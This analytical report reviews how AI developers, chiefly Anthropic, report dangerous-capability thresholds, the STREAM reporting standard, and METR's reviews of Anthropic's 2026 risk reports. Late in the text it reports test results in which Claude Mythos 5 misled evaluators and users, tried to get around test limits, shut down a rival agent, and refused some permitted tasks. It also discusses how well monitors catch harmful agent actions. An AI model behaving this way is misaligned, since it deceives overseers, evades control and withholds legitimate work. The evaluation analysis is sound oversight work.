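Anthropic published far more thresholds than the other two companies. Its May 2025 report covers two models, Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The main question was whether either needed ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic requires for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, so it applied the safeguards. It concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the thresholds of concern.

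| Biology test | Published threshold | Sonnet 4 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: people with the model against people without it | Up to 2.8 times the score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | Below |
| Long virology tasks | Under 50% rules the ability out; over 80% rules it in | 55% and 63.5% | In between |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above it | Crossed |
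| Bioweapons knowledge | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | Below |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A fully workable design that evades several screening methods | None | Below |
| LAB-Bench, four tasks | Human level on all four | Near human level on three | Below |

Sonnet 4 crossed one published threshold and scored in the middle zone of another test, where Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. Anthropic discounted the virology result because the older Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts. That is a reason to stop relying on the test, but it doesn't show that either model lacks the ability. Stein-Perlman complained that Anthropic mostly did not explain what the thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. The table supports his complaint, since readers can't work out what combination of results would have required ASL-3 safeguards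 for Sonnet 4.

He also called two of the thresholds absurd. In the planning trial, people without the model scored 25% on average. The upper threshold was five times that, or 125%, which no model could have reached. Anthropic gives an alternative, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without defining it in that passage. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, it is also impossible, because the average score would have to be 105%. If it means an average score of 80%, the threshold in the report on Sonnet 3.7, a model could reach it.

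The threshold for the knowledge questions is very high but reachable. A typical expert would match or beat another typical expert on roughly half of the questions. Both Claude 4 models beat the experts on 17 of 33, so they performed at about expert level, and Anthropic described this as "well below the threshold of concern". A developer can defend a high threshold by arguing that written questions are easier than laboratory work, much as Google argued for RE-Bench. The developer then has to explain why that difference justifies requiring ten extra questions out of 33.

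The lower mark of 2.8 mattered, and whether Sonnet 4 was safely below it depends on what the ± in the reported scores measures. Anthropic gives average scores of 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4 and 25% ± 13% without it, from groups of 8 to 10 people, but does not explain the ± beside these figures. If it measures the spread between participants, the 95% range for the ratio of the two averages is roughly 1.2 to 2.5, which is below the mark. If it is a 95% range for each average, the ratio could be from about 0.9 to 3.0, which extends above the mark.

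### Comparing successive reports

Stein-Perlman found another omission by comparing the Claude 4 report with the previous one. LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills. In the Sonnet 3.7 report, Anthropic called its LAB-Bench subset saturated and wrote that it "no longer consider[ed] it a valid rule-out evaluation". In the Claude 4 report, Anthropic used the same four tasks and the same threshold without mentioning this warning.

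The results were accurate. Opus 4 reached human level on three tasks but fell well short on the fourth, which involves reading figures, so it had not met a threshold that required all four. The omission made little difference to Opus 4, which got the stronger safeguards anyway. It matters more for Sonnet 4, because a reader would count LAB-Bench as one of the tests supporting the verdict. Anthropic still gave such a warning elsewhere in the same report, where it wrote that a programming test from METR was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out an ability. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for a later model, still lists the LAB-Bench subset among its biology results.

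The same comparison shows other changes. For Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic would have considered the virology threshold reached if the model performed at expert level in every subfield. For Claude 4, the model only had to match the experts' average, which makes the threshold easier to reach and therefore stricter for the developer. Sonnet 3.7 beat experts on 17 knowledge questions according to its own report, but on 18 according to the next one. Anthropic acknowledges that human grading makes this test unreliable.

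In the planning trial, Anthropic handled a change of marking scheme properly, up to a point. It disclosed that Deloitte, the consultancy that graded the plans, had updated the scheme since the Sonnet 3.7 trial, and it gave Sonnet 3.7's result under the new scheme. On that scheme, Sonnet 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 1.70, slightly more than Sonnet 3.7's 1.53. Sonnet 3.7's original figure was about 2.1, so without the new one Sonnet 4 would have seemed to help less.

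Anthropic kept the mark of 2.8, although the new marking scheme had cut the same model's result by about a quarter. If the scheme cut every model's result in the same proportion, Opus 4's 2.53 would have been about 3.5 under the old scheme, well over the mark. The change of scheme did not affect the decision on safeguards, because Anthropic judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger. If Anthropic had applied the mark mechanically, the change could have determined whether Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards.

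### STREAM: a standard for reporting tests

In August 2025, researchers from GovAI, METR, SecureBio, Stanford and elsewhere published *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, similar to CONSORT for clinical trials. They built on Righetti's earlier checklist and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

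| Group | Criteria | Example of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Scores that would rule an ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; agreement between graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Prompts, tools and safeguards in use during the test |
| Model performance | 3 | Range of uncertainty; number of runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Number and qualifications of the people who took the test |
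| Interpretation of results | 5 | Evidence that would have falsified the conclusion |

A grader scores each criterion as satisfied (1 point), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Each criterion has a written minimum for partial credit and further requirements for full credit. Only the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for human scores that a benchmark's designers published elsewhere if the report omits them. This rule saves readers from assembling the evidence from several documents.

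One of the two criteria that deal directly with missing pass marks covers individual tests. It requires the developer to state whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges, justify them and state whether it set them before or after running the test. If the test played little part in the safety assessment, the developer can say so instead.

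STREAM gives an invented example of a good answer. A developer registers in advance, with an outside body, that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill at troubleshooting laboratory work. The developer chose 60% because science undergraduates get that score, and because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would lead to further testing. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that few attackers would use.

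A test of this kind can only rule an ability out. Many arguments over the 2025 reports come from treating a high score as proof that a model has the ability, or from continuing to use the test after models score too high for it to rule the ability out.

The other criterion applies to the overall conclusion. The developer has to state what evidence would have changed it, and for full credit, whether it registered this in advance. In the worked example, a fictional developer tells the British and American government testing institutes beforehand that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of these five things happen:

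- The model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.
- It raises novices' success by 30 percentage points or more.
- Testers get past its safeguards at least 40% of the time.
- Internal tests show a major increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
- More than half of an expert panel thinks that safe release requires stronger safeguards.

Such a rule would have settled the main question about Sonnet 4, because it specifies how the results combine. Readers could also criticise the rule. Under it, a model that raised novices' success by 80 points and gave up its safeguards every time would meet only two of the conditions, so the developer would leave its risk level unchanged. It would be safer to let one extreme result raise the level by itself.

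STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A developer can satisfy it with a badly designed test or a reckless conclusion, as long as readers have enough information to notice the problem. As worded, the criteria seem to allow full credit for a pass mark set after the results were known, provided the developer admits it. The first version does not cover tests of hacking or AI research, and it is not sufficient for uplift studies or red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

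### Grading the three reports

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (the fuller version that Google published in June). All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. For most tests, two of them independently graded each criterion and recorded their reasons, but only one did the first grading of the Gemini report because time was short. The three then met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote, and sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them.

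The study counts the 28 criteria as 23 because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met in at least one report, and 8 were fully met. These totals combine the best reporting on any test by any company, so they overstate how much any single report disclosed. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its open-ended protocol test and 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic's best result for a single test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

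No report met any of the other seven criteria, even partly. None included an example question, a full account of how the developer had prompted and equipped the model, or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Reed and colleagues credit Anthropic with publishing a threshold for each test and note that OpenAI uses "indicative thresholds" internally. They accept that companies may have good reasons to prefer an overall judgement to a fixed rule. They ask only that a developer publish in advance an example of the results that would point to a much higher risk, and the developer could still change its interpretation later.

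Human experts' scores can make a model's test scores much more informative. Google plotted Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six biology and chemistry tests against those of earlier Gemini models, which shows steady improvement and little else. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the chart. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the experts, because they took a harder version of the test.

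The three companies were among the most open at the time, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reported. They also wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so the grades don't measure compliance with it.

### How a test's format can hide a difference

All three reports include the virology test, which should make it the easiest one to compare. The final version has 322 questions, according to SecureBio, which designed the test. OpenAI used an early version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

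| Model | Single answer | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3 | 59% | 44% |

o3 scored no higher than o1 in OpenAI's format. When SecureBio later tested both models in its own format, o3 scored nine points higher. Reed and colleagues suggest that better models may no longer have been able to score higher in OpenAI's format, which was easier. The question sets also differed slightly, which may account for part of the change.

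A hypothetical example shows why the harder format can separate two models. Suppose each question has five statements, and a model judges each one correctly 81% of the time. It gets all five right on about 35% of questions (0.81⁵). A model that judges each statement correctly 85% of the time gets all five right on about 44% (0.85⁵). A four-point difference on single statements becomes a difference of about nine points in the score.

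A pass mark for this test is therefore meaningless without the format. o3 would have scored above a 50% pass mark in one format and below it in the other. The human baseline also differs, at 40% in OpenAI's single-answer version and 22.1% in SecureBio's.

### Sensitive details and attestation

Developers have a legitimate reason to leave some things out of a public report. An example question could reveal a step in making a weapon, and a full description of the prompts could help people get around safeguards. Under STREAM, a developer can redact the dangerous parts of an example and still show how hard the question is. If redaction isn't enough, the developer can withhold the detail without losing credit, provided it confirms that it gave that information to an independent party, such as a government testing institute, and includes that party's attestation. The independent party might confirm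 that the developer tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

In both Claude reports, Anthropic wrote that some CBRN thresholds and results were too sensitive to publish, and that it had shared its complete assessment with its outside testers. This tells readers that someone else has seen the withheld numbers, but an attestation would also require the testers to state what they saw and whether they agreed with the conclusion. A developer that withholds a pass mark should also explain why, because the number alone rarely helps attackers.

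The reliability of an attestation depends on who gives it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also state their assumptions and which later changes to the model would make the results out of date.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested, 1.15 for how they tested it, 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid. Like STREAM, these scores measure only openness. A report that had no review would get full marks for review if it said so and justified it.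 The low scores still matter for attestation, because readers who don't know who paid the testers or what the testers could see have little reason to trust a statement that everything was in order.

### Reports since then

Later in 2025, according to a follow-up by Stein-Perlman, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology abilities, so they now had to argue that their safeguards were good enough. Pass marks for ability still matter for smaller models like Sonnet 4, and for risks such as cyberattacks. For the most powerful models, readers also need to know what test result would show that the safeguards had failed. The first version of STREAM does not cover tests of safeguards.

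Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reports were becoming more detailed, and the separate report that Google DeepMind published on Gemini 3 Pro that November is consistent with that. More detail has not always brought clearer pass marks, as Mowshowitz's complaint about the report on Gemini 4 Argon suggests. SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.6 does not state its biology thresholds, so it would not earn full credit on STREAM's criterion about scores. These two reports are too few to judge the industry by. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating their study on newer models, and such a study would be needed to establish how far the reports of 2026 follow STREAM.

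Many developers publish much less than these companies. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, rated the detail on biological and chemical tests as high for Claude Opus 4 and moderate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It had no such results to rate for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has since counted safety disclosures by nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Indian Express reported in October 2026. Of 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have run tests in private.

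The percentage is hard to interpret because it gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and the count goes back to years when few developers anywhere published such tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. Its more informative finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. SemiAnalysis notes that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish risks based on a model's abilities.

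SemiAnalysis counted any specific result, including results from toxicity or privacy tests, whether or not the developer had stated a pass mark. So at most 31 releases, and probably fewer, had a score that readers could compare with a stated limit. Only nine releases had results available at or before launch. Late results are least useful for models with downloadable weights, because a developer that finds a problem after release can't take back the copies.

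## Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: a survey whose lowest answer was "under 50%"

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and committed to risk reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). One section of the first report covers models that could do research by themselves. Anthropic based its assessment on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and rated the risk of a catastrophe "very low" without giving a number. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the outside evaluator METR agreed with the rating but found the report's evidence inadequate to support it.

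### The argument

Anthropic worries that a model able to automate research could speed up progress in fields such as weapons, robotics or AI itself. This could upset the balance of power between countries, or give an AI system with dangerous goals the means to pursue them. Its argument that Opus 4.6 does not pose this risk has four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
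2. It is therefore far from being able to automate all of Anthropic's AI research.
3. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. A model that can't fully automate research poses very little risk of this kind.

The second step is sound, because automating all of the company's research would include the entry-level work. METR thinks the third is probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI and human experts in several fields.

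The fourth step is weaker. AI could write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the direction of research, and METR points out that this could speed up AI progress enormously. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic describes the dangerous ability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. It concluded that its models were below that threshold, but most of its argument was about full automation. For acceleration, it relied on an early-stage analysis that suggested steady progress over the past year, and it had "low confidence" in that analysis.

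### Tests that no longer ruled anything out

Anthropic used to support the first step with automated tests. The table gives some results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model report for Opus 4.6.

| Task | Threshold | Opus 4.6 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing 45 hard software bugs | More than 22.5 fixed on average | 21.24 | Below |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times (427 with experimental tools) | Crossed |
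| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times | Crossed |
| Forecasting from past data, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 | Below |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of complex checks passed | 65.83% | Below |
| Small research projects | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Crossed |

The first test measures a level of ability below that of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged most of the other tests saturated and said its decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model" and wrote that the margin to the threshold was unclear. The risk report's section on automated research does not include these warnings, although Anthropic does say there that the ability is getting harder to rule out.

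The 427-fold result gives a reason to doubt the survey. It came from changing the scaffolding, the software around the model, and was more than double the best result from the standard setup. The survey asked staff to predict how much such improvements could achieve within three months. METR doubted that people could judge this well, especially for a model they had not used much, and Anthropic acknowledged that some of the staff's experience was with earlier versions of the model.

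### What sixteen "unlikely" answers could show

The question was whether better scaffolding and tools could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Replacing such a researcher was the capability threshold in Anthropic's framework when it released the model, though the company has since changed it. In the unpublished survey questions that Anthropic sent METR, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

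A respondent who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose the same answer, "under 50%", as one who thought it was 45%. Even if all 16 had chosen it right away, their estimates could have averaged anything from 0% to just under 50%. A larger survey would not have narrowed that range, even with 1,600 identical answers.

In both public documents, Anthropic described the question as asking whether the model could reach this level "with over 50% probability", so a careful reader could have worked out that "no" meant only a probability of 50% or less. But in its main survey summary in the system card, Anthropic left out the probability and wrote that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could be made into a replacement. Most readers would probably take this to mean that the staff had ruled it out.

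How much the missing precision matters depends on how likely a catastrophe would be if the model could replace a researcher. Suppose the acceptance threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, as in the invented safety case. If there is a 50% chance that the model can replace a researcher, the chance that this leads to a catastrophe can be at most 1 in 5,000. If there is only a 1% chance that it can, the second figure can be as high as 1 in 100. Anthropic gives neither figure, writing that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that it has no consensus on them. The survey answers could therefore be consistent with a very low risk, but showing this would require an estimate of the second probability.

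Anthropic also had not set a threshold in advance for how many positive answers would count against the model. It said it would "broadly expect" a model with the ability to receive many of them, across most or all of the company's areas of work, but readers can't tell whether five out of 16 would have counted as many.

### The five who first answered otherwise

According to the system card, 11 respondents initially said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with three months of improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic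 on reflection.

Asking about inconsistent answers was reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so any corrections could only make the model look less capable. If one in five respondents had misread the question, about two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" would have misread it, and Anthropic did not follow up with them. It could have avoided this problem by sending all 16 people the same clarified question. METR also warned that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. It found no sign of strong pressure, although it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

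The effect of the follow-up is easier to see in numbers, assuming that "likely" means at least a 50% chance and "already possible" means 100%.

| | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 22% | 66% |
| After follow-up | 0% | 53% |

An average of 22% would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the ability was very unlikely. The follow-up allowed for much lower estimates but gave no evidence that the true average was near zero.

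The highest average after follow-up is above 50% because one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Anthropic still wrote in the risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR considered this inaccurate because it counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR suggested saying that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. This wording would also show that some answers had changed, which Anthropic disclosed in the system card but not in the risk report's description of the survey.

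METR found smaller problems with the wording. The survey question specified "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, but Anthropic dropped that word in the risk report, which made the result look slightly stronger. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, the higher level of safeguards that the ability might require. In one table, Anthropic asked staff about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which could have nudged them towards doubting the model.

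### Better evidence than the survey

Respondents also said the model had trouble managing ambiguous week-long tasks, revising plans in light of new information and keeping track of large codebases. Some thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, but that the remaining problems would take significant effort to fix. These comments are more useful than the yes-or-no result because other people can test them.

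In the system card, Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 failed a "significant number" of real research tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. This is probably the best public evidence for the first step of the argument, because it describes what the model did rather than a forecast. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks there were, how it chose them or how many the model completed, so readers can't work out the failure rate.

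The survey's productivity figures are harder to interpret. Staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or double the output. Anthropic noted that these estimates were more modest than in earlier surveys, but those had mainly covered heavy users. This time it deliberately included infrastructure and maintenance staff, so the change may reflect who answered. METR had become sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their work after running controlled trials on software developers. This is a reason to distrust both the large productivity gains and the answers about replacement.

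Outsiders could see that the case was weak before METR's review. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the forecaster Peter Wildeford considered Anthropic's justifications flimsy. But nobody could confirm the lowest answer without the survey questions, or find the missing follow-up without knowing about the follow-ups.

### How METR rated the report

METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic gave it a supplementary document containing the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, an internal review of the risk report and some results from monitoring for faster progress. METR could also use material from its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the risk of Opus 4.6 deliberately undermining its users or developers. That material included five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public sabotage report,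 along with Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR rated the main claims separately for adequacy of information (whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly), analytical rigour (whether the reasoning supported the claim) and agreement (whether METR believed the claim, using evidence from any source). These are the ratings in the updated version of its review:

| Claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
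|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |
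| If confidence in the model's limits falls, risk reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Agree |

METR rated Anthropic's conclusion separately from the argument for it, so it could accept the conclusion without endorsing the argument. It was uncertain about Anthropic's inference from limited ability to low risk, but other evidence led it to agree that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model substantially automating any field that mattered. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

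Much of that evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model, so it can't justify the release in February, even if months of uneventful use can support a verdict in May. This kind of evidence will also be least helpful for a dangerous model, because it is available only after people have taken the risk.

METR's rating scale can make Anthropic's argument look stronger than it was, because a flaw can get a milder rating when other evidence supports the conclusion. METR calls an issue "critical" only if the issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion. It says it would have rated some of the issues as critical if it had not had enough other evidence against the risk. METR's written verdict is therefore a better guide than the table to whether Anthropic's argument would have worked by itself.

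METR recommended adding an answer such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It also asked for more respondents, neutral wording and a description of how long each person had used the model. A lower answer option would reveal much more about what staff believe, though few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. METR therefore also suggested tracking measures that could give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research and improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

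### The expected correction and the veto

METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the report as it stood on 27 April and includes a significant issue with adequacy of information because of the miscounted answer. METR removed that issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the sentence and add the word "modest". The "sufficient" ratings for information therefore assume a correction that Anthropic had not yet made. When it published both versions on 8 May, METR (2026) advised readers to use the original.

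It is unclear whether Anthropic made the correction. Its policy log, last updated on 26 May, has no entry for it, but the log mainly covers changes to the policy and might not include edits to a risk report. A dated note in the report would make this clear. Anthropic added such a note to the Opus 4.6 system card when it changed one test score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic later revised another part of the February assessment, raising one rating from very low to low after finding that it had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models.

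Anthropic's confidentiality agreement with METR also let the company redact sensitive information from the review and, because the process was a pilot, veto its publication entirely. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed METR to publish a critical verdict, which counts in its favour. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so a veto would have been hard to hide completely, but it could still have kept the findings from readers. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block publication.

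Readers also need to know whether redactions affect a reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. On 29 April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. This reduces management's control over who reviews the reports, but the log entry doesn't cover who can block publication.

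## Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: a revised threshold and redacted evidence

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The Next Web reported that it is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. The company's framework calls for a report every three to six months that sets out threats, evidence, safeguards and a review of past decisions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these reports among the most important commitments in a framework that Anthropic can change at any time.

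METR again acted as outside reviewer. According to its list of publications, *Updates*, it released a review of the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) on 20 October and a review of the section on automated research on 5 November. METR also published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which its staff studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In August, Anthropic had said it had not yet reached a doubling, the threshold in its framework.

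### How much worse "low" is than "very low"

In the August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it seems to have considered the risk close to the border between the two.

Readers cannot tell from the words alone where "very low" risk ends and "low" risk begins. In February, Anthropic gave no number for "very low" in its section on automated research. Suppose "very low" meant a chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year, and "low" meant anything from there to 1 in 1,000. The risk could then have risen slightly, from 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 9,000, or a thousandfold, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000.

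*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, counts four kinds of risk in the report and says that Anthropic raised its ratings for two of them, neither above "low". It says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although Anthropic had rated that risk "very low" in February. This may be the blogger's mistake, but such mistakes are easy to make when no numbers separate neighbouring ratings.

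Anthropic also raised its rating for help with known chemical and biological weapons, after finding that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The February rating had therefore relied on a false assumption about where the filters were running. A list of the platforms the filters covered would have given staff and reviewers something to check.

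The evidence on misalignment came largely from tests that put models under unusual pressure. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, a Japanese news report, describes several results for Claude Mythos 5. The model misled evaluators and users about the quality of its work and tried to get around the limits of test environments. When several agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, it shut down a rival agent. It also refused some permitted tasks, or tried to negotiate their scope, because it judged them harmful. Results from cybersecurity tests also contributed to the change in rating, though Anthropic withheld some of the details.

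To estimate risk from such results, Anthropic needs to know how often its models behave this way in ordinary work and how often its monitoring fails to stop them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives some of the figures needed. In August, Anthropic's research and engineering agents made more than 1 billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or roughly 21,000. Assuming every block was justified, about 1,100 harmful actions got through if the monitor caught 95% of them, and about 21,000 if it caught only half.

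A second system checks the agents' transcripts afterwards and sends about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, who would catch some of the missed actions. But in March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarised METR's position in late October as questioning the methodology but agreeing that the risk was low. METR had judged the February section on automated research similarly.

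### A threshold for the pace of progress

The threshold Anthropic used in August for automated research covers a case that the February staff survey missed, in which AI greatly speeds up research while people still direct it. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the report, quotes the definition in the company's framework as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

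In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Luisa Rodriguez paraphrases the threshold as two years of progress in one. She says that by the time Anthropic reaches it, the company plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its own AI development.

Defining the threshold as a doubling is an improvement. In February, Anthropic described AI that could "dramatically accelerate" research, which one reader might take to mean 1.5 times and another 10 times. Outsiders can compare an estimate with a doubling, and METR's November assessment made such a comparison possible.

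To apply the threshold, however, a reader also needs to know what counts as progress, which years set the normal pace, and whether AI must have caused the increase. Descriptions of Anthropic's position differ on the last point. The LessWrong quotation compares today's pace with an earlier period. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company does not yet believe its research is moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

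The two readings can give different results. Suppose, to take invented figures, that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index of ability and now gain 20. Without help from AI, more staff and computing power would have raised the gain to 13. The company's pace has doubled, but AI has multiplied it by only about 1.5 (20/13).

The readings can also differ in the opposite direction. If progress had become harder, the gain without AI might have fallen to 8 points a year. A gain of 16 points would then mean that AI had doubled the yearly gain, but the pace would be only 1.6 times the earlier one. This is realistic because METR expected diminishing returns to hold back any acceleration.

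### Code, tasks and opinions as evidence of pace

Anthropic reported in August that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into its products and internal systems, and that AI had made its research significantly faster. It also presented a chart in which, according to the LessWrong post, its models' abilities grew at an increasing rate, though the rate had less than doubled. Its best tests of research tasks had become too easy to show how close the models were to the threshold, and Anthropic was less confident in its conclusion than before.

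Other figures from 2026 are more precise but do not measure the pace of progress. In the second quarter, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He still concludes, though some of his colleagues disagree, that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

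The result depends on how much coding contributes to research. In one simple economic model, research output is a weighted geometric average of code and everything else. If code has a weight of one half and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. With a weight of one fifth, it gives 8^0.2, or about 1.5 times. Doubling research output requires a weight of at least one third, since 8^(1/3) = 2. Even doubling each researcher's output might not double the pace of progress, because researchers may have to wait for computing power to run experiments.

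Anthropic also has an index of how much of its research and development AI carries out. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a brief instruction, with human oversight. If people spent no time on that 26% and nothing else changed, they would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, or smaller, because people still spend time overseeing the tasks Claude leads.

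Staff gave by far the highest figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that staff using the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The figures came partly from informal Slack polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

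### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR worked on its assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

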